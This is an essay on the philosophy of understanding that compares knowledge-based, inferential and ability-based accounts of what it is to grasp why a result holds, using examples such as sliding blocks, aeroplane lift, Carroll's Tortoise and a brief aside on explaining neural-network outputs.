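# Whether Understanding Means Seeing Why a Result Holds or Having a Skill

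## What the dispute is about

Understanding why something happens takes more than knowing that it happens, and most philosophers who write about it think the difference has to do with explanation. Someone who understands why the tides rise and fall grasps the explanation of the tides. Philosophers disagree about what grasping an explanation involves. Some think knowing the correct explanation is enough. Others think a person has to see how the result follows from it, or be able to use it.

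Plato and Aristotle used the word *episteme* for a very demanding intellectual achievement, and several scholars now prefer to translate it as "understanding" rather than "knowledge", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). For Aristotle, a person with *episteme* of a thing grasps its cause. Modern epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) mostly worked on single facts, such as whether it is raining, and returned to understanding only at the end of the twentieth century.

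Two students, Ruth and Owen, have both learned why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Both can recite that gravity pulls the block straight down, the slope pushes on it at right angles to the slope's surface, and the two forces add up to a single force pointing down the slope. When somebody makes the slope steeper and asks what changes, Ruth can only repeat the explanation, but Owen can answer that the block picks up speed faster. He explains that less of the block's weight now presses into the slope, so the slope pushes back less and cancels less of gravity's pull.

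Owen has the physics right. If the block has mass *m*, the slope makes an angle θ with the ground and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, then gravity pulls the block with a force of *mg*, the slope pushes on it with a force of *mg* cos θ, and the two add up to a force of *mg* sin θ down the slope. As θ grows, the push gets weaker and the force down the slope gets stronger. On flat ground the push cancels the pull and the block stays put, while against a vertical wall there is no push and the block falls.

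Ruth and Owen could both predict that a steeper slope makes a sledge go faster, as anyone who has ridden one knows. But Owen derives his prediction from the explanation. The question is what he has that Ruth lacks.

The slope example comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, although his student is harder to classify than Ruth. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, imagines a beginner who has learned by rote where to draw the slope's push and who gets every exam question about inclined planes right. Beginners find this force difficult because the slope doesn't seem to be pushing. The student believes the correct explanation and has excellent grounds for it, yet on Strevens's view still doesn't fully understand why the block slides. If Strevens is right, Owen's answer about the steeper slope doesn't prove much by itself, since he might have drilled that too.

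### Kinds of understanding

People use the word "understand" for many things, but the dispute is mainly about understanding *why* something is so. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, contrasts this with understanding *that* something is so. You can be aware that the cat is on the mat and have no idea how it got there.

People also understand whole subjects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives politics and the presidency as examples. Philosophers often call this "objectual understanding", a term from Jonathan Kvanvig. It requires seeing the dependencies among many parts of a subject. Owen may understand why the block slides and still have a poor understanding of mechanics. The two kinds may need different accounts, so a philosopher can consistently hold that understanding why is just knowledge and that understanding a subject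 is something more.

Another kind of understanding is knowing how to do something. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, gives the example of a ballplayer who knows how to catch a fly ball but can't explain how he does it. The view that understanding is an ability is about understanding why, not this kind of know-how. Its defenders mean what Owen can do with an explanation, and the ballplayer may not have one.

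None of these is the same as the feeling of understanding, the small click of satisfaction when an explanation seems to make sense. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted the whole notion of understanding largely because of this feeling: a bad explanation can satisfy people perfectly well, and a good one can leave them cold. Henk de Regt, whose work helped to revive the topic, answered that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the real thing. Strevens's example is the young-earth creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They surely feel that they understand the canyon. They don't, because that isn't how it formed. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, likewise denies that understanding is transparent, which means that a person can't always tell from the inside whether they have it. (Psychologists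 have evidence of this for quite ordinary things, such as how a bicycle works.)

### The simple view

The obvious proposal, which Strevens calls the "simple view", is that understanding why a phenomenon occurs means grasping a correct explanation of it.

The simple view excludes creation、ist explanations by requiring an explanation to be "correct". An explanation can be correct without every sentence in it being literally true, which matters because scientists routinely use deliberately false models to explain things. The ideal gas model, for example, leaves out the long-range forces that real molecules exert on each other. Strevens interprets this omission as a true claim that those forces make no difference to the approximate truth of Boyle's law, the rule that a gas at a fixed temperature halves in volume when its pressure doubles. Not everyone accepts this treatment of idealised models,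 but it does give the simple view a way to distinguish the physicist from the creationist.

"Grasp" is the harder word. On Strevens's 2013 account, a person has to grasp both that the facts in the explanation hold and that they stand in the right relation to the result, which we can call the explanatory link. In the slope case, the link is the way the two forces add up to give a force along the surface. Theories of explanation differ over what the link is in general. For Hempel it was a logical argument with the result as its conclusion, and for others it is cause and effect in the world.

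Strevens argues that grasping these things requires more intimate contact with the explanation than simply knowing them. Suppose that Newton's theory of gravity is exactly true, and that someone knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that, given certain background conditions, they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows the explanatory facts and knows that the entailment holds, but can't see how it goes. Strevens thinks they therefore don't understand why Kepler's laws are true.

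He then declines to define grasp, writing that the nature of this contact between mind and world is "perhaps the deepest" question "in all philosophy". By 2024 he was calling grasp a metaphor and a placeholder, and proposing that it consists in an ability to recognise instances of the things an explanation mentions. There are many other proposals, and the simple view doesn't depend on accepting his.

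So someone can accept the simple view in full and still be unable to say how Ruth and Owen differ. Both have the same correct explanation, and saying that Owen grasps it and Ruth doesn't only restates the difference. "Grasp" is best read as a label for whatever a person needs, besides a correct explanation, to understand. The competing accounts are attempts to say what that is.

### Three accounts of grasp

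On the knowledge account, Ruth lacks knowledge. Newman (2014), in *EMU and inference*, describes a version by the philosopher Kareem Khalifa with three conditions: the person knows that the explaining facts are true, knows that the result is true, and knows of some particular link between them that it is the correct explanatory link. Ruth knows that there are two forces and that the block slides, but she may not know how the forces combine.

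On the inferential account, to understand a result a person must see, or be able to infer, how it follows from what explains it. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, argues that people understand a phenomenon by drawing causal and logical inferences from an explanation and building a mental model from them. In his comparison, a physics novice who has memorised the law of refraction and what it implies for rainbows doesn't understand rainbows, just as someone who has memorised a single game doesn't understand how to win at grandmaster chess.

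On the ability account, understanding means being able to use an explanation, theory or model. Alison Hills, for instance, requires "cognitive control", a set of abilities that includes following someone else's explanation, putting it in your own words and drawing the conclusion from the reasons for it. Owen's handling of the steeper slope would then be part of his understanding, while the other accounts could treat it as only a sign that he understands.

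The accounts overlap a good deal. Drawing a conclusion from reasons is an inference, so one of Hills's abilities is exactly what the inferential account requires. Newman also argues that knowing the explanatory link is itself know-how, knowledge of how to do something, and that this know-how doesn't reduce to knowledge of facts. His inferential account therefore looks like a modest kind of ability account. But he thinks de Regt, who also holds an ability account, asks for too much by requiring people to be able to construct explanations from a theory. Newman replies that someone can understand why an aeroplane stays up by following the explanation and seeing that the conclusion follows, even if they can't produce any derivation of their own.

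Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, you must be someone who would have got the colour right if it had been different. Khalifa grants that abilities play a part in understanding but denies that they are special. Strevens suspects it is unwise to insist on a sharp line between knowledge and ability here, though he still finds the division useful.

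Almost everyone agrees that people who understand a result can usually do things that people who only recite it can't, so the dispute is narrower than the labels "seeing why" and "having a skill" suggest. One question is whether understanding consists in these abilities or only tends to come with them. The other is whether the know-how involved is anything more than knowledge of facts.

### Neural networks and explanations of them

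A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. It turns an input into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. Training sets the weights automatically, by measuring the error in the outputs over many examples and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An engineer can print out every weight and still not know why the network labelled one chest X-ray "pneumonia" and the next "healthy". A feature attribution explains such an output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it, for example how strongly each patch of the X-ray pushed the output towards "pneumonia". A mechanistic explanation describes the internal parts and steps that produced the output, such as a group of units that responds to cloudy patches and a later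 group that combines those responses. Either kind of explanation can be wrong about the network. An explanation that reports what actually produced the output is called faithful.

Even a faithful explanation may not be about what a person wants to understand. Suppose the X-ray network relies on a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its films, because that hospital's patients were sicker than most. A doctor who learns this understands why the network output "pneumonia", but she has learned nothing about the lungs in the picture.

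John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a fuel gauge. A driver who glances at the gauge to form a belief about the petrol is using the gauge as a vehicle. Someone who takes the gauge apart to see how it works has made it the object. Similarly, the doctor can use her network to understand pneumonia or try to understand the network itself, and she can succeed at one and fail at the other. A historian of chemistry can also understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned idea that burning things give off a special substance, very well, but this won't help her understand fire.

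### What could count as evidence

Some of the evidence that understanding differs from knowing comes from language. French has separate verbs for knowing (*savoir*) and understanding (*comprendre*), as does German (*wissen* and *verstehen*), and Hills notes similar pairs in Russian, Hebrew, Danish and Irish. Hannon calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems fair, because a language can have one word for a thing and another for one of its varieties. Hills also acknowledges that "you understand why, but you don't know why" sounds wrong, which is awkward for the view that the two are distinct.

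Philosophers rely much more on imagined cases like the ones above, in which someone has a piece of knowledge or a skill and the reader judges whether they understand. But readers disagree about these cases. Hills describes someone who has correctly worked out from a history book why Napoleon was a great general, and ignores a trusted teacher who mistakenly denies that he was one. She finds it natural to say that this person understands without knowing, while Hannon reports that he doesn't find it natural at all. Surveys can show which judgment is more common, but not that it is right.

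Scientists' and mathematicians' practice also provides a test of an account of understanding, since they have their own standards for when a result counts as understood. An account is probably bad if it implies that most working physicists don't understand physics. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, mentions experiments, interviews and surveys as ways to investigate understanding empirically. Researchers can teach people an explanation and then test what they can do with it. For an explanation of a neural network, for instance, they can ask people to predict the network's output on new inputs.

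Such tests measure performance, which limits what they can settle. Defenders of all three accounts expect people who understand to do better than people who don't, so a high score fits each account about equally well. Researchers can learn more from people who know the explanation but can't use it, and from people who get the right answers with no idea why they are right.

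## Whether knowing the correct explanation is enough

On the knowledge account, to understand a result is just to know its explanation. If that is right, understanding why needs no theory of its own, because epistemologists already study knowledge and philosophers of science already study explanation. Kareem Khalifa argued along these lines in 2012, against de Regt and others who wanted a separate theory of understanding. His three conditions require a person to know the explaining facts, to know the result, and to know that a particular link between them is the correct one.

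Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, describes these three conditions as a foil for de Regt's view rather than a final account, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that understanding takes more. Such a critic needs an example of someone who satisfies all three conditions and still doesn't understand.

Most of the difficulty comes from the third condition, which requires you to know that a particular link is the right one. If a mechanic tells you that the rattle has something to do with the exhaust, you know that a link exists, but you don't know which link it is. The conditions leave open how specific the link has to be, and much of the argument depends on that.

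### The boy and the fire

Duncan Pritchard offers a possible case of knowing why something happened without understanding why. A small boy and his family come home to find that their house has burned down. He asks the fire chief why, and he believes her when she tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. She is a reliable source and he knows what the words mean, so he seems to know why the house burned down. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why, saying that he has "no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire" (quoted in Grimm, *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*).

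Whether the boy meets Khalifa's conditions depends on what he must know about the link between the faulty wiring and the fire. He knows that the wiring was faulty and that the house burned down. If he only needs to know that the one caused the other, he meets the conditions, and the knowledge account implies that he understands. But the conditions may also require him to know how the wiring caused the fire: a loose connection resists the current, the resistance turns electrical energy into heat, and the heat sets fire to whatever is touching the wire. The boy knows none of this, so on that reading the knowledge account implies, as Pritchard holds, that he doesn't understand.

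Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, still uses a child like this one to separate knowing from understanding, and describes a logic that defines the difference precisely. Write *t* : φ for "*t* explains φ". A person knows why φ if there is some *t* such that they know that *t* : φ. To understand why φ, they need two explanations, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and have to know that *t*₂ : (*t*₁ : φ). In the fire example, *t*₁ is the faulty wiring and *t*₂ is the story about resistance and heat, which explains why faulty wiring explains a fire. This agrees with Pritchard's verdict, but on this analysis the boy lacks one more piece of knowledge, which the fire chief could also have told him.

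Grimm thinks the boy's trouble is that he doesn't know the cause, at least not in the way that matters. He uses arithmetic as a model. Suppose you trust a calculator that 207 plus 86 is 293 instead of adding the numbers yourself. You know a necessary truth, but only on the calculator's authority. If a friend adds that the sum is *necessarily* 293, you still don't see that it couldn't have been any other number, because you're taking that on trust too.

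Grimm says the same about causes. The boy might accept that faulty wiring caused the fire, and be ready to repeat it to his friends, without seeing how the fire depended on the wiring. Or he might see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm holds that only seeing this dependence brings understanding, and he suspects that nobody can really believe a "because" sentence without seeing it. A boy who could only repeat the words might just believe that whatever the fire chief said is true. He then wouldn't know that faulty wiring caused the fire, so Pritchard would have no counterexample.

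Pritchard could object that the boy needs to see more than this, since he still can't say how faulty wiring starts fires. Grimm replies that he understands why his eyes water when he chops onions, because he knows that it's the onions and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds escape from a cut onion understands it better, but it would be odd to say that Grimm doesn't understand it at all. And if understanding required the chemistry, somebody could ask why it didn't also require basic physics, and by that standard hardly anyone would understand anything.

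The onion example is convincing as far as it goes, but the boy can't answer some easy questions about the fire. He can't say, for example, whether the house would have burned if the family had switched off the electricity at the mains before going out. Anyone who knows how a bad connection heats up will say no, because without a current there's no heat. The boy sees only that bad wires led to a fire. Grimm can call this a difference of degree. But he counts seeing a dependence as "a kind of ability" and denies that its object is a proposition, the sort of thing a sentence states, while Khalifa's three conditions are all about knowing that something is so. Grimm therefore keeps the idea that understanding is knowledge of causes only by using "knowledge" more broadly than Khalifa's conditions do.

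### The same explanation of flight for a child and a class

Newman gives an example that is harder for the knowledge account to handle, because two listeners hear the same words. The explanation they hear, taken from Khalifa, is that an aeroplane's wing is curved on top and flat underneath, so the air moves faster over the top than along the bottom. The slower air below presses harder than the faster air above, and the difference in pressure makes flight possible.

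Newman imagines telling his four-year-old daughter that planes fly because the air pressure is greater below the wings than above them. She knows what a plane and a wing are, can memorise the explanation, and believes it because she trusts him, but she has no idea how a hang-glider or a helicopter stays up. His philosophy of science students hear the same explanation. Many have forgotten their physics, but they know roughly that pressure pushes things, so they see why greater pressure below means lift and that a hang-glider works the same way. They couldn't say what would happen if the wing were twice as big. A few students who have taken more physics could, but Newman thinks understanding doesn't require this. In his view, the other students already understand why planes fly, while his daughter only knows the explanation.

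Unfortunately the explanation isn't a good one. The pressure difference is real, but the curved top and flat bottom don't account for it. Paper darts fly with flat wings, and stunt planes fly upside down. Nor does the shape tell you why the air on top should go faster. The popular answer is that this air has further to go and must catch up with the air below, and Newman himself points out in a note that this is wrong. NASA's teaching site, which he quotes, starts somewhere else: the wing turns the flow of air one way, and by Newton's third law the air pushes the wing the other way. Both surfaces of the wing do some of the turning. To get the total force **F**, engineers add up the pressure over the whole surface of the aircraft,

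**F** = ∫ *p* **n** d*A*,

where *p* is the pressure on a small patch of area d*A* and **n** is the direction in which the air pushes on that patch.

This matters for Khalifa's first condition, because nobody can know that the facts in an explanation are true if they aren't. Strictly, neither the daughter nor the students know a correct explanation of flight from what Newman told them. The students' success with the hang-glider is also a little odd, because a simple hang-glider's wing is a single sheet of fabric with no flat underside. They got the right answer by relying on the part of the explanation about pressure and ignoring the part about shape. We can still use the case if we pretend that the explanation is correct, but Newman has another case that doesn't require this.

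Two logic students learn that "not both A and B" entails "if A, then not B". One of them knows what each sentence means, and knows from her teacher that two standard rules allow the step, but has no idea how to get from the one sentence to the other. Her classmate sees that the two sentences come to the same thing. If you don't own both a cat and a lizard, then if you own a cat you don't own a lizard. A table of the possibilities sets out what she sees:

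| A | B | Not both A and B | If A, then not B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

The last two columns match in every row. Both students know that the entailment holds, but only the classmate follows it.

### Newman's inferential model

Newman describes what the classmate has by borrowing from psychologists who study how people read science textbooks. A reader can remember the wording of a passage and what its sentences state. A reader may also build a mental model of the situation, including what causes what. This requires inferences because texts leave gaps. For example, someone who reads that a driver threw a cigarette out of the window, and then that a fire destroyed acres of forest, infers without noticing that the cigarette started the fire. Newman cites a 2001 study by Cain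 and colleagues in which children with poor comprehension had trouble with such inferences even when they remembered the necessary information.

In his later paper, Newman describes the mental model as a network of if-then rules. "Ordinary rules" represent the sentences of the explanation, such as the one about faster air over the wing. "Inference rules" join, or "couple", the ordinary rules, so that the thought of faster air triggers the thought of lower pressure, which triggers the thought of an upward force. Someone knows an explanation when the ordinary rules are active, and understands it when the correct inference rules couple them. People acquire inference rules by generalising from examples and making exceptions when a generalisation fails (birds fly, but penguins don't), and rules that predict well get stronger.

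Newman argued in 2012 that the correct inferences are the ones that lead to whatever makes the cause a cause. If Cs cause Ps, then to understand a particular P a person has to infer what about C brings P about. The more of these inferences they make, and the more important the inferences are, the deeper the understanding. This is close to Wei's explanation of an explanation, except that Newman thinks a person who has only heard the result of the inference, without drawing it themselves, doesn't yet understand.

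An obvious objection is that the daughter doesn't know the explanation, because she doesn't know what "pressure" means. Newman replies that even if having a concept involves being ready to draw some inferences with it, it can't involve being ready to draw all of them. A student may know what "not both A and B" means and still need an example before she sees that it entails "not A or not B". He cites his students' midterm exams as proof. The reply works for the logic students but less well for his daughter, because if she can't connect pressure with pushing, it's hard to see what she thinks pressure is.

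Newman would have Khalifa's third condition say that the person knows *how* *l* is the correct link. He treats this as know-how because inferring "requires our doing something". That reason is not enough. You have to open a box to find out what's inside, but you learn a fact about the contents, not a skill at opening boxes. Drawing an inference could likewise leave a person knowing one more fact. Newman's cases don't settle whether know-how in general reduces to knowledge of facts.

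### More facts, or better knowledge

Khalifa answers that the students know things the daughter doesn't, such as that a pressure difference explains how a hang-glider stays up. On his view, the more a person can explain, the more they understand. He recognises that this can't be the whole answer, because someone could teach the daughter the sentence about hang-gliders too. So he turns to the link between the wing and the lift. Let *l*₁ be a rough description of that link, and let *l*₂ be *l*₁ plus a description of the properties that produce it. The students know that *l*₂ is the correct link, while the daughter knows only that *l*₁ is.

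But she could still memorise *l*₂. Khalifa's other answer is better. Like Sullivan, he holds that knowledge itself involves abilities. He can therefore accept that understanding does too, provided these are only the reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation. He is even willing to treat Newman's model as a "friendly elaboration" of his own view.

Khalifa (2013), in *Understanding, Grasping and Luck*, holds that understanding requires the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones. People typically do this by asking what evidence there would be if each explanation were true, and rejecting those whose evidence is missing. He imagines two people at the scene of a fire. Tommy can tell real firefighters from people in costume, but he would believe any explanation a real one gave him. Mira can't spot a fake firefighter, but she can tell a correct explanation of the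 fire from an incorrect one, whoever offers it. Khalifa is confident that Mira understands and leaves it open whether Tommy does.

Newman's daughter does badly by this standard, since she would presumably have believed her father if he had told her that planes hang from very long strings. But Pritchard's boy would also have believed the fire chief's mistakes, and people normally say that a child knows what an expert told him without checking whether he could have caught a mistake. Khalifa softens the demand by letting standards vary with context, so that a layperson has fewer rival explanations to rule out than a scientist does. Even so, if understanding requires some ability to evaluate explanations, it requires more than knowing something from testimony usually does. Khalifa can reasonably call the result a demanding kind of knowledge, but he can't also say that ordinary knowledge of a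 correct explanation is enough.

### What the Tortoise proved

Suppose the daughter does memorise *l*₂. Khalifa could add *l*₃, a description of why the properties in *l*₂ matter, and she could memorise that. Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, published the general form of this problem in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise consider a small piece of geometry:

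- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to accept that as well, and writes it down:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C, but asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles tells him that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, once Achilles has written it in his notebook as D, and they then add E in the same way. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

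Achilles can never win this way, because each time he states the link between the premises and Z, that statement becomes another premise, and the longer list then needs its own link to Z. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to the dialogue that Carroll received no replies to it in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

Carroll's dialogue proves that accepting a further premise, even one stating that the conclusion follows from the others, isn't the same as drawing the conclusion. At some point a person has to infer the conclusion from the premises, and that step can't be another premise. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson for logic, that a system needs rules of inference as well as axioms.

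Z followed from A and B before Achilles wrote down anything else, and the argument didn't need C. So the story doesn't show that his original argument had a gap, or that nobody can justify an inference.

The regress also does not prove that what the Tortoise lacks is a skill, because everything that happens to Achilles is compatible with both Peter Winch's reading and Laurence BonJour's. Winch thought the Tortoise lacked a skill. In a passage that Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes, he says that learning to infer "is learning to do something". According to Grimm, BonJour instead came to think that the mind apprehends the connection itself, and that believing a sentence about the connection comes afterwards.

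The Tortoise also differs from Newman's daughter in that it won't believe the conclusion, whereas she has believed all along that planes fly. She has trouble connecting that belief with the explanation. The regress still applies to her because she can believe any sentence describing the connection without connecting that sentence to the rest. So Khalifa can't close the gap between her and the students by listing more facts about the link if a person could learn those facts by rote. The regress doesn't count against a different reply, which he can still give, that anyone who really knew C would be ready to infer Z from A and B, and that the Tortoise is only mouthing C.

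### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Someone who infers does something the Tortoise doesn't. According to Paul Boghossian's Taking Condition, they take their premises to support their conclusion, and they draw the conclusion because of that. Boghossian (2014) is writing about reasoning with beliefs, as a mental process. His condition would separate reasoning from other ways one thought can lead to another, such as when the thought of rain reminds you of your grandmother.

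This sounds like what Newman's daughter lacks. She believes the explanation and she believes that planes fly, but she takes the first to support the second only in the sense that her father has told her it does. It's hard to say what taking is, though. If it is believing that the premises support the conclusion, it is much the same as believing C, and the Tortoise believes C. Wright (2012) concludes that Boghossian should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doesn't think the condition is incoherent, but argues that it can't explain all the inferential knowledge people ordinarily think they have.

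Some inferences plainly do involve taking the premises to support the conclusion. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes a person who asks what follows from something they believe. It strikes them that some claim follows, they check that it is no less plausible than the denial of their original belief, and then they accept it. Working out a proof can be like this, but Boghossian admits that most reasoning isn't. Someone who remembers that it rained last night simply concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian grants that this seems to involve no such taking, although an adult would be capable of it.

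*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) rejects the condition but starts from a related observation. G. E. Moore noticed that it would be strange to assert "it's raining, but I don't believe it". It would be just as strange to think "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The paper proposes that an account of inference should explain why this is strange, whether or not the account includes anything like taking.

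The dispute matters for understanding because Newman's inferences are mostly of the quick kind. He describes them as automatic and says learners often don't notice them. If every inference involves taking, then anyone who makes the right inferences has some view of how the result follows. If Wright and Smithies are correct, a person could perhaps make the right inferences without any such view, with each rule setting off the next. Newman would then have to explain why this is better than "plug and chug" calculation, which he refuses to count as understanding.

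### The flagpole

A person who sees that a conclusion follows may not have an explanation of it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres tall casts a shadow 10 metres long. The shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which is 1, and this calculation explains why the shadow is that long. The pole's height can also be calculated by multiplying the shadow's length by the tangent. This calculation is just as valid, and a surveyor might well use it, but it doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, because the shadow's length doesn't cause the pole's height.

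Changing the pole's height or the sun's angle shows which length depends on the other. With the sun at 45 degrees, sawing a 10-metre pole down to 5 metres shortens its shadow from 10 metres to 5. If the sun instead climbs to 60 degrees, the uncut pole's shadow shrinks to about 5.8 metres, but the pole stays 10 metres tall.

Khalifa objects to Newman that a person can use a correct rule to infer a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and still have no explanation of the height. Newman had already tried to deal with this by arguing that, in a mental model, the concept of a flagpole activates others such as "nation" and "patriotism", which point to the people who decided how tall to make it. But that only describes what a well-informed person happens to think of, and a surveyor who had never heard of flags would be just as wrong to explain the pole's height by its shadow.

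Newman's 2012 formula does better because it requires inferences to whatever makes a cause a cause, and a pole's shadow doesn't cause its height. But then the causal facts are what separate explanations from mere deductions. The inferential account therefore needs something very like Khalifa's third condition: a person has to follow the right link, and the link is right whether or not they follow it.

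### What imagined cases can establish

Pritchard's example is a counterexample to the knowledge account only if the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why. Which of these claims Grimm can dispute depends on details that Pritchard's story mostly leaves out, such as whether the boy had ever seen a frayed cable spark.

Khalifa makes a similar complaint about another burning-house case. Nero comes home to find his house in flames and asks a firefighter what caused it. She tells him, correctly, that it was a faulty breaker box. She is one of the few real firefighters there. Most of the people in uniform are on their way to a costume party and would have told him something false. Pritchard thinks Nero understands why his house is burning but doesn't know why, because he got the answer by luck. Khalifa objects that the story leaves out what else they talked about. If the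 firefighter named the breaker box and hurried off, there is little reason to think Nero could evaluate the explanation, and so little reason to say that he understands. Khalifa would prefer cases without testimony, which would also rule out Pritchard's boy and Newman's daughter.

A well-built case can still refute the view that knowing an explanation is correct always brings understanding. Newman's logic students do this better than the children, because we can stipulate that they know the same sentences and the same entailment, and it's easy to believe that one of them sees what the other doesn't. But the case doesn't show what the seeing consists in. Khalifa can say that the better student knows a more detailed link, and Newman can say that she knows how to make an inference. To choose between them, we would need a student who knew every fact about the link but couldn't use it, or one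 who could use it perfectly without seeing why the conclusion followed.

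## Accounts that make understanding an ability

Alison Hills thinks that someone can know every fact in an explanation and still be unable to use it. Sullivan (2018), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, quotes her example of a book about a cat called Tibbles. You learn from the book that Tibbles is a cat, that she is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. Hills says that you could know all this and still lack the ability to connect these facts yourself. That's hard to imagine with a cat, since almost everyone who knows the word "mammal" can make the connection. It gets easier if Tibbles is a tardigrade and the book tells you that she is therefore an ecdysozoan. You can repeat this, but you may have no idea whether a spider is an ecdysozoan too. (It is. They are the animals that moult.)

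### Cognitive control

Hills compares grasping an explanation to holding an object, such as a ball. You can turn over, squeeze or throw a ball in your hand, but you can't do any of that with a ball in a shop window, however clearly you see it. Hills thinks that when you grasp why something is so, you have the same sort of control over the relationship between the reason and the thing it explains.

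She spells out this control as a list of abilities. Let *p* be the thing explained and *q* the explanation. Someone who understands why *p* correctly believes that *p* because *q*, and can do the following:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*
2. explain why *p* in their own words
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is likely
4. conclude from *q*′ that *p*′, where these are similar to *q* and *p* but not the same
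5. come up with *q* when they learn that *p*
6. come up with *q*′ when they learn that *p*′

For example, a bathroom mirror fogs up when you have a shower because the hot water makes the air warm and damp while the mirror stays cold. A cubic metre of air can hold about 23 grams of water vapour at 25 °C, but only about 13 grams at 15 °C. So if air at 25 °C holds 20 grams per cubic metre and cools against a mirror at 15 °C, the excess vapour settles on the glass as droplets. Here *p* is that the mirror fogs up, and *q* is that warm, damp air is cooling against cold glass.

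If you followed that paragraph, you have the first ability. For the second, you might tell a child that the water in the air turns back into drops when it touches something cold. You have the third if you can predict that the glass will fog when you hear that it is cold and the room is full of warm, damp air. The fourth is drawing a conclusion about a new case, such as that a hotel mirror with a heater behind it will stay clear, or that a friend with glasses who comes out of the snow into a steamy kitchen won't be able to see. The fifth is the reverse of the third, where you see a foggy mirror and can say why it's foggy. The sixth is explaining a new case, such as why a cold can of lemonade is wet on the outside on a summer's day. You explain that the water came out of the air, while a person who had only memorised the explanation of the mirror might guess that the can was leaking.

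Some abilities on the list are harder than others. Ruth, who could recite why a block slides down a slope, can follow the explanation and give it when asked about that block. But she lacks the fourth ability, because she can't say what happens when the slope gets steeper. Most of the difference between understanding and reciting therefore comes from the requirement to handle similar cases. Hills doesn't specify how similar they have to be. Clouds also form when damp air cools, but many people who can explain the mirror and the can would never think of clouds, and it would be harsh to say that they don't understand the mirror. This vagueness isn't a serious fault, because understanding comes in degrees.

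On the third ability, Hills says in a passage Sullivan quotes that when you draw the conclusion, you don't have to represent *q* as your basis for it, or even be aware of *q*. You only have to believe *q* correctly and reach *p* on that basis, so Hills doesn't require anyone to consciously see how the result follows. Newman's model also relies on this sort of inference.

### Representations you can change

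Hills aims to explain only understanding why. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as Representation Manipulability*, wants an account that also covers understanding an event, a person or a work of art. He starts by observing that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it, but that understanding is mental, so the manipulation only has to take place in the mind. An astronomer can't do anything to a star, but she can work out what it would do if it were twice as heavy.

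On Wilkenfeld's account, to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that you can change in small ways to draw useful conclusions about it or deal with it effectively. If you understand why the mirror fogs, you have a representation of damp air meeting cold glass. You can swap the cold glass for warm glass in it and see that the fog goes away. You can also swap the damp air for dry air, which might lead you to open a window.

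What counts as useful depends on the context in which somebody says that you understand. Suppose that a father can explain why the mirror fogs and knows that opening the window will help. When his children say that he understands foggy mirrors, they are right. Engineers at a company that makes heated mirrors might say that he doesn't, because he can't work out how warm the glass has to be. They would be right too, even though his abilities haven't changed. The word "tall" also depends on context, since someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player.

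Wilkenfeld also lets practical effects determine which representations give a person understanding. This raises the question of whether a representation has to be accurate. Navigators can find their position by treating the sky as a sphere that turns around the Earth with the stars fixed to it. A sailor who took this literally could change his representation, by moving the ship south or the date forward, and use it to predict correctly which stars he would see. On Hills's account, he wouldn't understand why the stars rise, because the real reason is that the Earth turns.

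Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy Understanding*, handles such cases by treating accuracy and intelligibility as separate measures of how good an understanding is, and he defines intelligibility so that it entails abilities. The sailor then does well on intelligibility and badly on accuracy. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) goes further and drops the requirement of accuracy. On that account, to understand is to be able to manipulate a representation to satisfy whatever interests matter in the context, so if the sailor's interest is in getting home, he understands the sky. That seems too generous as an account of understanding *why*, because the sailor would still give a wrong answer if asked why the stars rise, even if he gets home safely.

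### Abilities as part of understanding or as signs of it

Being able to explain the foggy mirror is good evidence that you understand it. The ability accounts make the stronger claim that understanding it *consists* in being able to do such things.

One objection is that people still understand things while they are asleep and not explaining anything. In *The Unity of Understanding*, Bengson (2017) lists among the core features of understanding that it is a standing state, distinct from the predictions and actions that come from it. But abilities also persist when they aren't being used. A potter can still make vases, in the relevant sense, while she's asleep, and a chess player keeps her skill when she puts the board away.

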